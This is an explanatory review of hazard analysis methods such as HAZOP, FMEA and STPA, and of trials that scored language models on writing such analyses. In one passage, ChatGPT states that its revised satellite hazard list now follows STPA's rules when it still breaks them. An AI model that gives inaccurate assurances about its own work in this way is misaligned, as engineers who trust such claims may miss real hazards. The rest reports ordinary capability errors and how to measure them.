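Since the early 1990s, US regulations have required hazard analyses for certain processes involving highly hazardous chemicals. Kaszniak, who worked at the US Chemical Safety Board, drew on its accident investigations in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) and concluded that companies still misapplied hazard analysis methods and left hazards undetected or underestimated.

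Skilled teams also miss things. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a system that removes carbon dioxide in a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP, and independent reviewers looked for gaps in it. The team produced 436 actions but did not identify a requirement about cutting off the supply of seal gas when the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shuts down automatically. This gap contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running.

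The researchers then had a separate team apply STPA to the same system. The team's members had over a decade of experience with the method, worked from general design information from before the plant opened, and knew nothing about the fire. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. Leveson reports that the most significant difference was in what the HAZOP had not adequately considered.

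This comparison is fairer than most, but Leveson created STPA, and the plant was one where the HAZOP had already missed something. The comparison therefore cannot be used to estimate how often HAZOP teams overlook serious hazards, or how often STPA would do better. Leveson says there have been very few scientific comparisons of the two methods, and that many published ones compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners on very simple systems. Comparisons of STPA with FMEA and fault trees have similar limits when the analysts are students.

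The results of STPA also depend on how well people carry it out. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of an STPA project that was not producing the expected results. The auditors reviewed the team's hazards, control structures and unsafe control actions, interviewed the people involved, and found clear gaps in how the team had applied the method. The audit happened through "serendipity" and the support of an influential insider who knew STPA, so other projects with similar gaps may never be audited.

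Analysts can also miss a hazard because of a belief that used to be correct. In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were warming it up with ethylbenzene. According to Leveson, everyone there believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst in the reactor. Tests had once shown this to be true, but nobody had repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed. The new composition had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. The plant's analysts could have learned of the danger from those incidents, if they had heard about them and recognized that the same danger applied to their reactor.

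### Weeks and people

Most published figures on the effort a hazard analysis takes also come from hospitals. Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, estimated the average from published studies. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes their estimate for a typical hospital FMEA as eight people and eight 90-minute meetings.

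| FMEA | People | Staff time | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, each of Shebl's teams | 7 | 42 hours in meetings | 50 |
| Lung radiotherapy, Gilmore and Rowbottom | 7 | 29.5 hours | 36 |
| Average hospital FMEA, Franklin and colleagues | 8 | 96 hours in meetings | Not given |
| Most extensive radiosurgery analysis cited by Gilmore and Rowbottom | Not given | 258 hours | 409 |

The longest of these would take one person about seven working weeks. Calendar time can be longer because busy specialists have to find hours when they can meet. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite three radiosurgery centers that needed two to six months each. For HAZOP, AIChE's *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks* reports that a three-person team at Imperial Chemical Industries, which took part in the method's early development, met regularly over several months.

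Some hazard analyses never get done. During a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight assessments. They dropped seven of the other topics because the participants had no time.

The time available also affects how much detail an analysis contains. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team recorded "a planner produces an undeliverable plan" as one failure mode, even though it could have many causes, and the paper describes balancing time against detail. A language model could quickly write out each cause separately, but somebody would still have to read them.

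### Errors and legitimate differences

Two hazard analyses of the same system can differ without either being wrong. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers would construct five different fault trees for the same system, because they would divide it up differently, choose different levels of detail and draw on different experience. This is plausible, but he does not test it. Primatech, a consultancy, similarly says that engineers doing a HAZOP can divide a process into nodes in more than one way. It expects the alternatives to give equivalent results but acknowledges that nobody has proven this empirically. Guiochet adds that analysts may interpret the same guide word differently.

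Two teams can also rate the severity of the same hazard differently and both be right, if they assume different settings. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia.

Other differences involve an error by at least one team. A list that omits a real and serious hazard within its scope is incomplete, however sensibly the team divided up the system. Teams can also be wrong about how often a failure happens. On the London teams' scale, a probability score of 8 meant about once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. If two teams give the same failure in the same hospitals scores that far apart, at least one of them has misjudged its frequency.

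Comparing the protective measures that two analyses recommend can help show whether they found different hazards or described the same ones differently. One team may list a stuck relay under "relay" and another under "temperature too high", but if both recommend an independent cut-out switch, the difference hardly matters. Shebl's two teams made 26 and 39 recommendations, and only nine were on both lists. Some of the rest may have been different remedies for the same problem, but with so little overlap, it is unlikely that the teams had only described the same hazards in different words.

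### A human analysis as an answer key

Researchers often score a language model's hazard analysis against a reference analysis, which is written by engineers and serves as the answer key. Recall is the share of the reference hazards that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's hazards that appear in the reference. For example, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* compared the output of four models with a single worksheet prepared by experts.

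Suppose someone scored Shebl's second team in this way, with the first team's list as the key. Counting the 17 shared failures as one entry each, the second team would get

recall = 17/50 = 34%, and precision = 17/50 = 34%

These low scores belong to seven health professionals who worked in the same hospitals as the people who wrote the key. Low scores alone therefore don't show that a language model is worse than a human team. To judge that, researchers need at least a second human analysis of the same system, scored against the same key.

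Precision is the more misleading of the two measures because it counts every listed hazard that isn't in the answer key as a mistake. A model that listed "nurse omits a dose" would have had lower precision when scored against either London team's list, even though omitted doses were the failure that staff reported most often. Experts can reduce this problem by judging each extra hazard on its merits, although reviewers also disagree with one another.

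A high score can overstate how complete a model's analysis is. A model that reproduced both London lists perfectly would have 100% recall against them but would still miss nine of the 22 reported incidents. Researchers can improve the answer key by combining several independent analyses, and can use the overlap between them to estimate how many hazards they all missed. For designs already in service, researchers can also add failures from incident records that the analysts never saw.

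## Trials in which safety experts graded a language model's analysis

Answer keys written by people are incomplete, so several research teams have instead had safety experts judge a language model's hazard analysis. The model then gets credit for a real hazard even if no earlier analyst had listed it. Most of these trials used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. The error rates are out of date, but the kinds of mistakes the experts found are still worth checking for.

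### Right answers for wrong reasons

Diemert and Weber ran one of the first such trials on their water heater, with a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. They described the system in four parts: its elements, the connections between them, a few assumptions, and the hazard. They then asked one question at a time, always using the same template:

Could [element] [guide phrase + command] result in [hazard]?

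The guide phrases were the ones STPA uses to find unsafe control actions, such as "not provided", "too early" and "applied too long". One question was whether the controller could overheat the outlet water by sending the enable signal too early. The simplest heater needed six questions, while two more complex versions, which added valves and another feedback loop, needed 28 and 44.

Diemert and Weber both had experience with STPA and graded the answers themselves. They marked every word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

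| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something correct and useful | Answers with an error | Share of words marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Moderate | 28 | 20 | 14 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 | 36% |
| All three | 78 | 50 | 46 | 27% |

An answer counted as useful if any part of it was useful, but only about a third of all the words were both correct and useful. The share of incorrect words was more than three times as high for the most complex heater as for the simplest. Even the most complex heater was far simpler than most machines that need a hazard analysis.

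The graders looked at ChatGPT's explanations as well as its yes-or-no answers, because a correct answer could come with a misleading explanation. When they asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outlet water above 90 °C, ChatGPT correctly answered no, but it said the valve "does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out of the tank". This is wrong, because the incoming water cools the tank. Someone who believed the explanation might conclude that opening the valve too late is also harmless, although the heating element would then keep warming the water with no cold water coming in.

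Diemert and Weber still found the explanations more useful than a bare yes or no would have been. Reading them, including the wrong ones, made the two analysts think critically and often gave them ideas that were not in the answer. They also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" as synonyms. The difference matters in a hazard analysis because engineers may have to guard against an unlikely event if it could kill someone.

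The two graders agreed closely, but they measured their agreement after discussing their differences, and they were testing a method they had proposed. Other reviewers might have disagreed with them about which text was useful.

Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found in a 2024 trial that experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. That figure alone does not show how many of the mistakes were dangerous, because an expert might correct anything from loose wording to false physics.

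### Good lists and bad numbers

On November 4, 2023, Collier and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 for FMEAs of six kinds of consumer products that had had large recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. Their paper appeared in a 2025 journal issue, but its main results are for a model from 2023.

The researchers entered the same six prompts for each product, asking in turn for the failure modes, an FMEA table, ways to reduce the risks, and guidance for designers, users and regulators. They recruited graders through three professional organizations, and 13 people with at least two years of experience in consumer product safety took part. The graders produced 24 assessments on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), covering every product except bath toys.

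| What the professionals graded | Average score | Share rating it good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the failure modes | 3.38 | 79% |
| Correctness of the failure modes | 3.25 | 71% |
| Severity scores | 2.58 | 46% |
| Likelihood scores | 2.35 | 30% |
| Detection scores | 2.30 | 35% |
| Completeness of the risk reductions | 3.13 | 71% |
| Correctness of the risk reductions | 3.25 | 71% |
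| Guidance for designers | 2.71 | 54% |
| Guidance for users | 3.13 | 67% |
| Guidance for regulators | 2.46 | 42% |

ChatGPT did better at listing what could go wrong than at scoring it. Several professionals were surprised by how many failure modes it found, including some that were not obvious. But one could not tell what data the scores were based on and thought they made the failures look too severe and too common. Another objected that ChatGPT gave poor drainage, which could flood a house, a severity of only 5.

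The scores themselves may be part of the problem, since human teams also disagree widely about them, as Shebl's two hospital teams did. A professional who rates ChatGPT's scores as poor might rate a colleague's just as poorly.

The professionals also commented that ChatGPT often confused failure modes with their causes. For the hammer, it listed a slippery grip as a failure mode, but the failure is losing hold of the tool, and a slippery grip is only one possible cause. They considered some of its remedies impractical, such as building eye protection into a hammer or placing fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers. One professional remarked that the advice about hammers would make as much sense for steak, cars or airplanes.

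The most serious fault was that ChatGPT failed to identify the fire extinguisher's pressure vessel, a major component that can burst and that outside inspectors have to check regularly. Fire extinguisher failures have been in public records for decades, so a model trained on public text should have found this hazard relatively easily.

ChatGPT's remedies were better than these complaints might suggest. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard through design. If they can't, they guard against it, and they rely on warning people only as a last resort. Collier and colleagues found that 63 of ChatGPT's 114 suggestions were meant to eliminate a hazard, 17 were meant to guard against one and 34 relied on warnings or training, though some of the suggestions would not have worked.

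The average completeness score of 3.38 is hard to judge because the professionals knew they were grading a chatbot and graded no FMEAs written by people for comparison. An ordinary engineer's first draft might have scored higher or lower.

Collier and colleagues also gave the prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each model listed some helpful items that the others had left out, and some invalid ones. Combining the lists would therefore cover more hazards, but the researchers found doing so by hand very laborious.

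### Following the rules of a method

A model can describe many of the ways satellites fail and still be unable to carry out an STPA. *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) describes an attempt to get a correct list of hazards from ChatGPT. Thomas, an MIT researcher and co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, uploaded the handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite.

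ChatGPT's first list of hazards included a malfunction of the thermal control system. STPA treats this as a possible cause of a hazard, because a hazard has to be a state of the whole satellite. Thomas repeated the rule and asked for a new list. The new list came with a statement that the hazards now followed the guidelines, but it included an onboard processing unit that fails to carry out commands, which breaks the same rule.

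After 22 prompts, two hours and 6,400 words, Thomas had two acceptable hazards. People who had analyzed satellites before had arrived at three:

- The satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions.
- It enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit.
- It cannot collect or return its mission data.

Even with an expert coaching it, ChatGPT left one hazard off its list. Thomas estimates that a newcomer to STPA needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and 10 to 20 minutes to carry it out, and that an expert needs another 10 to 20 minutes to review the result. ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a newcomer would, and the expert had to supervise it for the full two hours.

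The session took so long because ChatGPT corrected only the mistakes Thomas pointed out, whereas a human beginner who learns that one entry is wrong will usually check the others for the same mistake. ChatGPT changed as few words as possible and later stopped following rules it had already applied. When Thomas asked it to start over, it kept making small changes to its original list. It also seemed to reuse phrases from published analyses, including some that were outdated or wrong.

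Thomas was most concerned that the incorrect results looked reasonable. A team still learning STPA has the most to gain from a quick draft but is also the least likely to notice that it is wrong. He also analyzed the expert's own role and identified failing to correct a wrong or incomplete result as one unsafe control action. This could happen because the expert receives too much text too quickly, or believes ChatGPT's assurance that it has avoided the common mistakes.

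The trial tested ChatGPT's ability to follow STPA's rules much better than its knowledge of satellites. Under the broader definition in MIL-STD-882E, a failing thermal control system could count as a hazard, and an FMEA would certainly list it. STPA's rules still have a purpose, because an analyst who starts from failed components tends to overlook accidents in which every part works. Thomas also tried only one system, and he compared the session's length with typical times for human beginners without timing anyone on the same task.

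*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Google's Gemini. Each model carried out an STPA and an analysis using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which models how everyday variations in work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format, but neither model analyzed the system as a whole or followed up on its answers to earlier prompts. Failing to follow up is a serious weakness in STPA, where every step builds on the one before. A model that does not use the hazards it identified earlier might list unsafe control actions that lead to none of them.

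In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid asked whether "fast but flawed" analysis could still be useful. That depends on how long it takes to find the flaws. A reader can go through a list of possible failure modes for a hammer in a few minutes and cross out the silly ones. Thomas, by contrast, spent two hours getting two sentences that he could have written himself in much less time.

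### Software that decides what to ask

Thomas acknowledged that he had used simple, natural prompts because others had proposed doing so, and that he had not tried prompts designed for STPA. His results therefore don't show what a model can do with better instructions or inside purpose-built software.

Better instructions alone have had mixed results. When Collier and colleagues tried several common prompting techniques on ChatGPT 3.5, its answers were still vague and contained logical errors. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues divided a HAZOP of a portable water production plant into several prompts, gave the model worked examples and had it reason in steps. They then asked system experts to review the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the output. They present the model as support for the early stages of a HAZOP, but say caution is still necessary.

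Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, explains that a single request such as "list hazards" does not suit safety work because the answers vary in structure and engineers can't easily trace them back to the design or review them systematically. Its tool for HARA, the automotive procedure, restricts the model to certain tasks and has engineers review the output at checkpoints. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) similarly describes software for managing an STPA with a built-in model.

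Tetteh and colleagues at Iowa State University published a detailed example in July 2026 of a pipeline in which ordinary software determines which questions the analysis must answer and a language model answers them. The engineer provides a short description of the system and a list of candidate commands.

1. The software records which model, settings and system description it is using, so that someone can check the run later.
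2. It adds a list of written principles to the model's instructions. These tell the model, for example, not to invent safety standards and to give every safety constraint a condition that engineers can test.
3. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure in its own words.
4. The software goes through the control structure and creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action.
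5. The model fills each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why that type does not apply.
6. For every unsafe control action, the software creates another slot, and the model fills it with a constraint that would prevent the action.
7. Eight automatic validators check the finished analysis for faults such as vague wording.
8. If the engineer has chosen more than one model, the software compares their analyses.
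9. The software blocks the PDF and email versions until the validators find no errors or the engineer gives a written reason for overriding them. The engineer can always read the working version.

STPA has four types of unsafe control action, so the number of slots in step 4 is

slots = 4 × number of commands

where a command that two controllers can give counts twice. The simple water heater has one controller and one command, which makes four slots. A model might fill them like this:

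| Type of unsafe control action | Entry for the enable signal |
|---|---|
| Not given | Does not apply: the water stays cold |
| Given | The controller starts the signal when the outlet water is already close to 90 °C |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Does not apply: the water only warms up sooner or later |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | The controller continues the signal as the outlet water passes 90 °C |

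This arrangement removes some of the problems Thomas and Kaya's team encountered. The model can't skip a type of unsafe control action without leaving a visible empty slot. It also doesn't have to rely on a long conversation history, because the software calls it afresh for each step and supplies the earlier results that step needs.

Tetteh and colleagues tested their written principles with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behavior, such as inventing a citation or dropping a type of unsafe control action. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score was 1.03 without any principles, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 principles written for safety analysis. This supports the objection that Thomas's plain prompts put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. But the researchers wrote the scoring rules, and the test measured how well the model avoided bad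 behavior, not how many real hazards it found.

### A full table from an incomplete diagram

The software can make sure every slot is filled, but it creates the slots from a control structure that the model wrote freely. If the model leaves out a controller or one of its commands, the software won't create slots for it.

Suppose the model's diagram of the water heater contains only the electronic controller and omits the owner, who is also a controller because they set the temperature. All four slots are full, so the analysis appears complete, but none of them prompts the model to consider the owner's setting. Adding the owner creates four more slots, including one for a command that is unsafe when given. There, the model could record that the owner sets 40 °C and *Legionella* grows in the tank.

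The tool also depends on the list of hazards, which the model writes freely too. If the list omits bacteria, a model might correctly judge that a low setting leads to none of the listed hazards and mark the slot as not applicable.

The tool's results show how much the diagram matters. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a controller for landing a drone. On average, GPT-4o produced 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, although both worked with the same software and principles. When the tool analyzed its own design, the counts were 48 and 248. Both are multiples of four, as expected if they include all four slots for each command. In that case, GPT-4o's diagram had 12 commands and Claude Sonnet 4's had 62.

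A longer list is not always better, because a model can split one command into several that lead to the same hazards. But two diagrams of the same system can hardly both have the right level of detail if one is five times as large as the other, and the software would report every slot as full for both.

To help with the diagram, the tool comes with "starter packs" of common losses, hazards and controllers for automotive, medical, aviation and industrial systems. These should be most useful for designs that resemble earlier ones. For a novel design, engineers would have to check the control structure themselves, which they can do in an interactive mode that lets them add or change items after each step. An hour spent checking the diagram may find more missing hazards than an hour spent checking the slots, because each command missing from the diagram also leaves out four slots.

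The algorithm also stops at the constraints and omits STPA's last step, the search for causes, where an analyst would find the water heater's misplaced thermometer.

### What validators and votes can check

The validators look for patterns in the text. They flag vague words such as "adequate" and "timely", compare cited standards with a reference list, and reject claims that the analysis is ready for certification. They also check that each constraint names someone responsible. These checks take few resources to run and catch faults that human reviewers find tedious to look for.

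The checks for vagueness and responsibility cannot show whether a statement about the machine is true. For example, the constraint "The controller shall stop the enable signal within one second of the outlet water reaching 95 °C" would pass them because it names a controller and gives a limit that engineers can measure. But the hazard begins at 90 °C, so a heater that met this constraint could still scald someone.

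A filled slot can also hide a technical failure. During the trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave incomplete responses for eight slots, and the software entered them as "not applicable". The software recorded each substitution, so an engineer can find these entries and run them again, but someone who reads only the table could mistake them for a judgment that the command is safe.

Comparing several models addresses a different problem, which is that one model may overlook something another finds. The tool removes common words such as "the" from each entry and measures how many of the remaining words two entries share:

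similarity = words in both entries / words in either entry

The software treats two entries as the same if their similarity is above 0.4. Suppose one model writes "controller keeps enable signal on too long" and another writes "controller holds enable signal too long". If the software removes "on" and "too", the entries share four of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.67 and they match. A third model might describe the same problem as "heating element stays energized past the limit". This entry shares no words with the other two, so the software would report a disagreement.

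Such false disagreements are common. An earlier version of the tool compared the entries' labels and reported total disagreement when models merely used different names for the same controllers. When Tetteh and colleagues tried a program that compares the meaning of sentences, it matched 43 to 61 percentage points more of the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints than the word count did. An engineer who receives the tool's list of disagreements will therefore spend much of their time reviewing differences in wording.

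When the models really disagree, the engineer learns of a hazard that at least one of them missed. Agreement is weaker evidence because models trained on much of the same text may miss the same hazard.

### Why graders overlook omissions

Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that practicing safety engineers have not yet scored their tool's analyses, and call this the most important validation still to be done. Expert grading would show how many of the 183 unsafe control actions are correct, how many repeat one another and how many are worth an engineer's time. It would show less about hazards missing from the list.

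Graders can find errors by reading the model's analysis, but to find an omission, they have to think of the missing hazard on their own. The design of some trials makes it impossible to check for omissions. In early runs, ChatGPT suggested further dangers for the water heater, such as water freezing in the tank. Diemert and Weber then added a sentence to the prompt to rule these out, so their trial could not measure whether ChatGPT would find hazards that its users had not named.

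Collier and colleagues asked their graders what was missing, and the graders identified the pressure vessel. Thomas could see that a satellite hazard was missing because other people had already published lists of satellite hazards. In both cases, specialists already knew about the omitted item.

Suppose a new machine has 20 serious hazards and a model lists 14 of them. The graders think of four of the six it missed, so they know of 18 hazards and report that the list is 78% complete. Once the engineers add those four, everyone involved would regard the list as complete, although it would still lack two hazards that neither the model nor the graders identified.

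The health professionals in the London hospital study might well have approved an AI-written list that didn't include omitted doses, even though these are a common failure. Experts who grade the analysis of a novel design have even less to draw on, and Siddique argues that reading the model's list first would further narrow what they look for. Experts can avoid that influence by writing their own list before they see the model's, but only failures in tests or in service can reveal a hazard that is missing from both.

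## Comparisons with engineers' own analyses, and benchmarks

Scoring a model against engineers' analyses has advantages over expert grading, even though those analyses have gaps. Once the engineers' list exists, the comparison takes little work to repeat for each new model and can cover hundreds of systems. It also reveals hazards the model missed, which a grader would otherwise have to think of unaided.

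### What a score against an answer key measures

Suppose engineers have listed 40 hazards of a machine and a model lists 100. Of the model's hazards, 28 each match a different hazard on the engineers' list. Then

recall = 28/40 = 0.70, and precision = 28/100 = 0.28

Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.40

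Going by these numbers, the model appears to find most of the hazards but lists them among many mistakes. Whether that is true depends on the 72 unmatched entries. If a panel of experts reviews them and finds that 30 are real hazards the engineers missed, while the other 42 are wrong, trivial or repetitive, the machine then has 70 known hazards and the scores change.

| | Engineers' list as the key | After the experts' review |
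|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | 40 | 70 |
| Hazards the model found | 28 | 58 |
| Model's recall | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Model's precision | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Engineers' recall | 1.00 by definition | 0.57 |

The model's list is the same in both columns, but in the second it is more complete than the engineers' own list. The first column would have been correct if the experts had rejected all 72 entries. The original score can't distinguish between these two situations, and both are plausible because two human teams often produce quite different lists.

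The score also depends on how leniently someone matches differently worded entries. Accepting five more pairs as matches, such as "relay sticks closed" with "heating element stays on", would raise the model's original recall from 0.70 to 0.83.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* contains an example of a correct answer that counted as a mistake. The researchers took five systems from the *STPA Handbook* and had a model decide, for 75 pairs of hazards and losses, whether the hazard could lead to the loss. They used the handbook's links as the answer key. For a radiation therapy machine, the model found all four of the handbook's links and proposed four more, so its precision was 50%. One of the extra links connected the hazard that a bystander is exposed to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". That link clearly belongs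 in the analysis, but the handbook omits it, even though leading experts on the method wrote the table and it covers only 16 pairs. Counting the link as correct raises the precision to 5/8, or 63%.

### STPA with different amounts of human help

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's results with published STPAs of two systems. One was an automatic emergency brake, which stops a car when the driver reacts too late. The other adjusts customers' electricity use to keep demand within what the grid can supply. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the work:

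- The experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT carried out the whole analysis in one go.
- The experts requested one step at a time but did not examine the answers.
- The experts requested one step at a time, analyzed each answer and used what they learned to write the next question.

With a single request, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some of those in the published analyses. Both step-by-step schemes found everything in the published analyses and more. The scheme in which experts examined each answer found the most, but it took the most time and skill.

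Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT may outperform human experts if people use it carefully. Their comparison can't establish this, because no team of experts repeated the analysis without ChatGPT. Experts who re-examine a published analysis may well find more hazards without ChatGPT's help.

The published analyses were also an undemanding standard. The one for the emergency brake lists only four unsafe control actions for the brake command. It also lists a missing or inaccurate sensor signal as a hazard, although under the *STPA Handbook*'s definition this is a possible cause of a hazard. Thomas had to correct the same kind of mistake in ChatGPT's satellite analysis.

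The wording of the prompt affected completeness and correctness differently. For each of 38 commands in the electricity system, the researchers tried a plain question, a general template that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, and an STPA template that named the parts of an unsafe control action. The STPA template raised the share of correct entries by about nine percentage points over the plain question, but produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than the general template. The general template's longer list may be preferable in hazard analysis, since an engineer can cross out a wrong entry but may never notice that one is missing.

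Qi and colleagues found no significant effect of the control diagram's complexity, whereas in Diemert and Weber's study the share of incorrect words tripled between the simplest and most complex water heater. Only five of Qi and colleagues' 54 commands came from simple diagrams, so a modest decline in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Their data are still hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about eight percentage points between the simplest and most complex diagrams.

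The researchers expect models to help most with hazards that are widely documented but that a particular team overlooks. They separate these from the hazards of emerging technologies, which general knowledge does not yet cover and which analysts therefore have to study case by case. If the researchers are right, a model would help with the familiar parts of a novel design but much less with the new parts.

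*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* also reports a test in which GPT-4o analyzed an aircraft's wheel brakes. Unlike the ChatGPT versions in earlier trials, GPT-4o could read the control diagram as an image. The researchers gave it the diagram, the losses, the hazards and several examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which describe how a hazard could arise. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

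The score for the scenarios is much less impressive than it looks. The researchers had copied the hazards from the handbook, including some that were examples from other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. As a result, 22 of the 50 scenarios, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", had nothing to do with the aircraft's brakes. The graders marked all 22 as correct and useful. The researchers defend this on the grounds that STPA allows a scenario to link directly to a hazard, and the satellite hazard was on the list. But an engineer analyzing brakes would have had to discard these scenarios, leaving 27 useful ones.

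### FMEAs with and without similar examples

*FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024) drew on IBM's 714 expert-written FMEAs of industrial equipment and set aside 72 of them to test models against. A model first had to list a machine's components from a description of a few words. In a separate test, it received the correct description and components and had to list the "failure locations", the points where the machine might fail.

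The researchers ran each test in three ways: without an example, with a randomly chosen FMEA as an example, and with FMEAs of the most similar equipment in the database. The table gives the recall for failure locations.

| Model | No example | Random example | Similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

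A random example mainly shows the model what an FMEA should look like, and it made almost no difference to Llama 2's recall. FMEAs of similar equipment more than doubled it, so they must have supplied something beyond the format, most likely what engineers had already written about comparable machines. A novel design has no such FMEAs, so its situation is closer to the first two columns, where recall never exceeded 0.24.

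These three models are very weak by current standards, and a recent one would probably find far more without examples. Some of the low scores may also reflect IBM's conventions. A model with no access to the company's FMEAs has no information about which names they use for parts or how finely they divide a machine.

In practice, mistakes in the component list would carry over to the next step. With examples of similar equipment, Llama 2 found 48% of the components. If it can find failure locations only on components it has listed, and its misses in the two steps are independent, it would find about 0.48 × 0.56 = 27% of the failure locations. IBM's tool reduces this problem by letting an engineer correct each list before the model continues. For equipment missing from the database, Lynch and colleagues suggest giving the model manuals and process documents. A new machine's suppliers might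 be able to provide these for its parts.

### HAZOP worksheets that look right

An AI-generated hazard analysis can score high on similarity to experts' work even when most of its scenarios are invalid. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini each received the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, valves and instruments, and produced worksheets dozens of pages long. All four models had F1 scores above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

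HAZOP worksheets resemble one another because they use the same guide words, part names and stock phrases. Consider two possible entries for the water heater:

- More temperature: the relay sticks closed, the heating element stays on, and the outlet water overheats.
- More temperature: the relay sticks open, the heating element stays off, and the outlet water overheats.

The entries differ by only two words, so they would score as nearly identical on most measures of text similarity. But the second is nonsense, because a heating element without power can't overheat the water.

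Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of these were valid, an engineer would have to pick out about 13 valid scenarios from the 34. The models' safeguards also relied heavily on procedures. For the water heater, a procedure might require the owner to test the water before bathing, whereas a cut-out switch would protect an owner who forgets.

Llama, the cheapest of the four models, produced a worksheet for about one cent. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a multi-step process that writes about 200 rows in 20 minutes. If an engineer needs three minutes to check each row, checking them all takes ten hours. Liang and Sin compared models and workflows with one another and used experts' qualitative judgments, because few industrial HAZOPs are available as answer keys.

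### Three thousand cases of unintended acceleration

Carmakers carry out a hazard analysis called HARA under ISO 26262. Earlier work on using models for HARA, such as *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025), compared them with experienced engineers on individual case studies. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases, with reference answers from certified safety engineers who had analyzed them in workshops for real vehicle projects. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of these cases, so it is a much better guide to recent models than the trials with early versions of ChatGPT.

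In every case, the car produces unintended drive force, but the road, weather, visibility, speeds and nearby road users vary. The model receives these facts and has to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then rates the risk, states a safety goal and estimates how quickly the car's systems must respond to the fault.

Each case also specifies what has gone wrong and which hazard this creates for the vehicle. SAFARI therefore tests how well a model can describe and rate a known hazard in a particular situation, but not whether it would identify a hazard such as unintended acceleration without being given it.

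HARA's three ratings are severity (S, up to 3), exposure to the driving situation (E, up to 4) and controllability (C, up to 3, with 3 the hardest to control). ISO 26262 turns these into an ASIL with a lookup table, which gives the same result as adding them:

| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less, or any rating of zero | QM |

QM stands for "quality management". It means that the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough and the hazard needs no special safety measures.

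In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h at an intersection while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 meters ahead. The engineers rated severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. A model produced the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, for a total of 10 and ASIL D. Even at a steady 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to cover the distance, which Wu and colleagues consider a realistic chance to avoid the collision. Overrating the hazard in this way would make the carmaker spend too much on safety, but underrating a hazard is more dangerous.

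### Good descriptions and poor ratings

The models' scores varied greatly by task. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.97 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, 0.63 for the physical consequences and 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the harm. No model scored higher than 0.20 for the chain of events, while the best score for naming the people at risk was 1.00.

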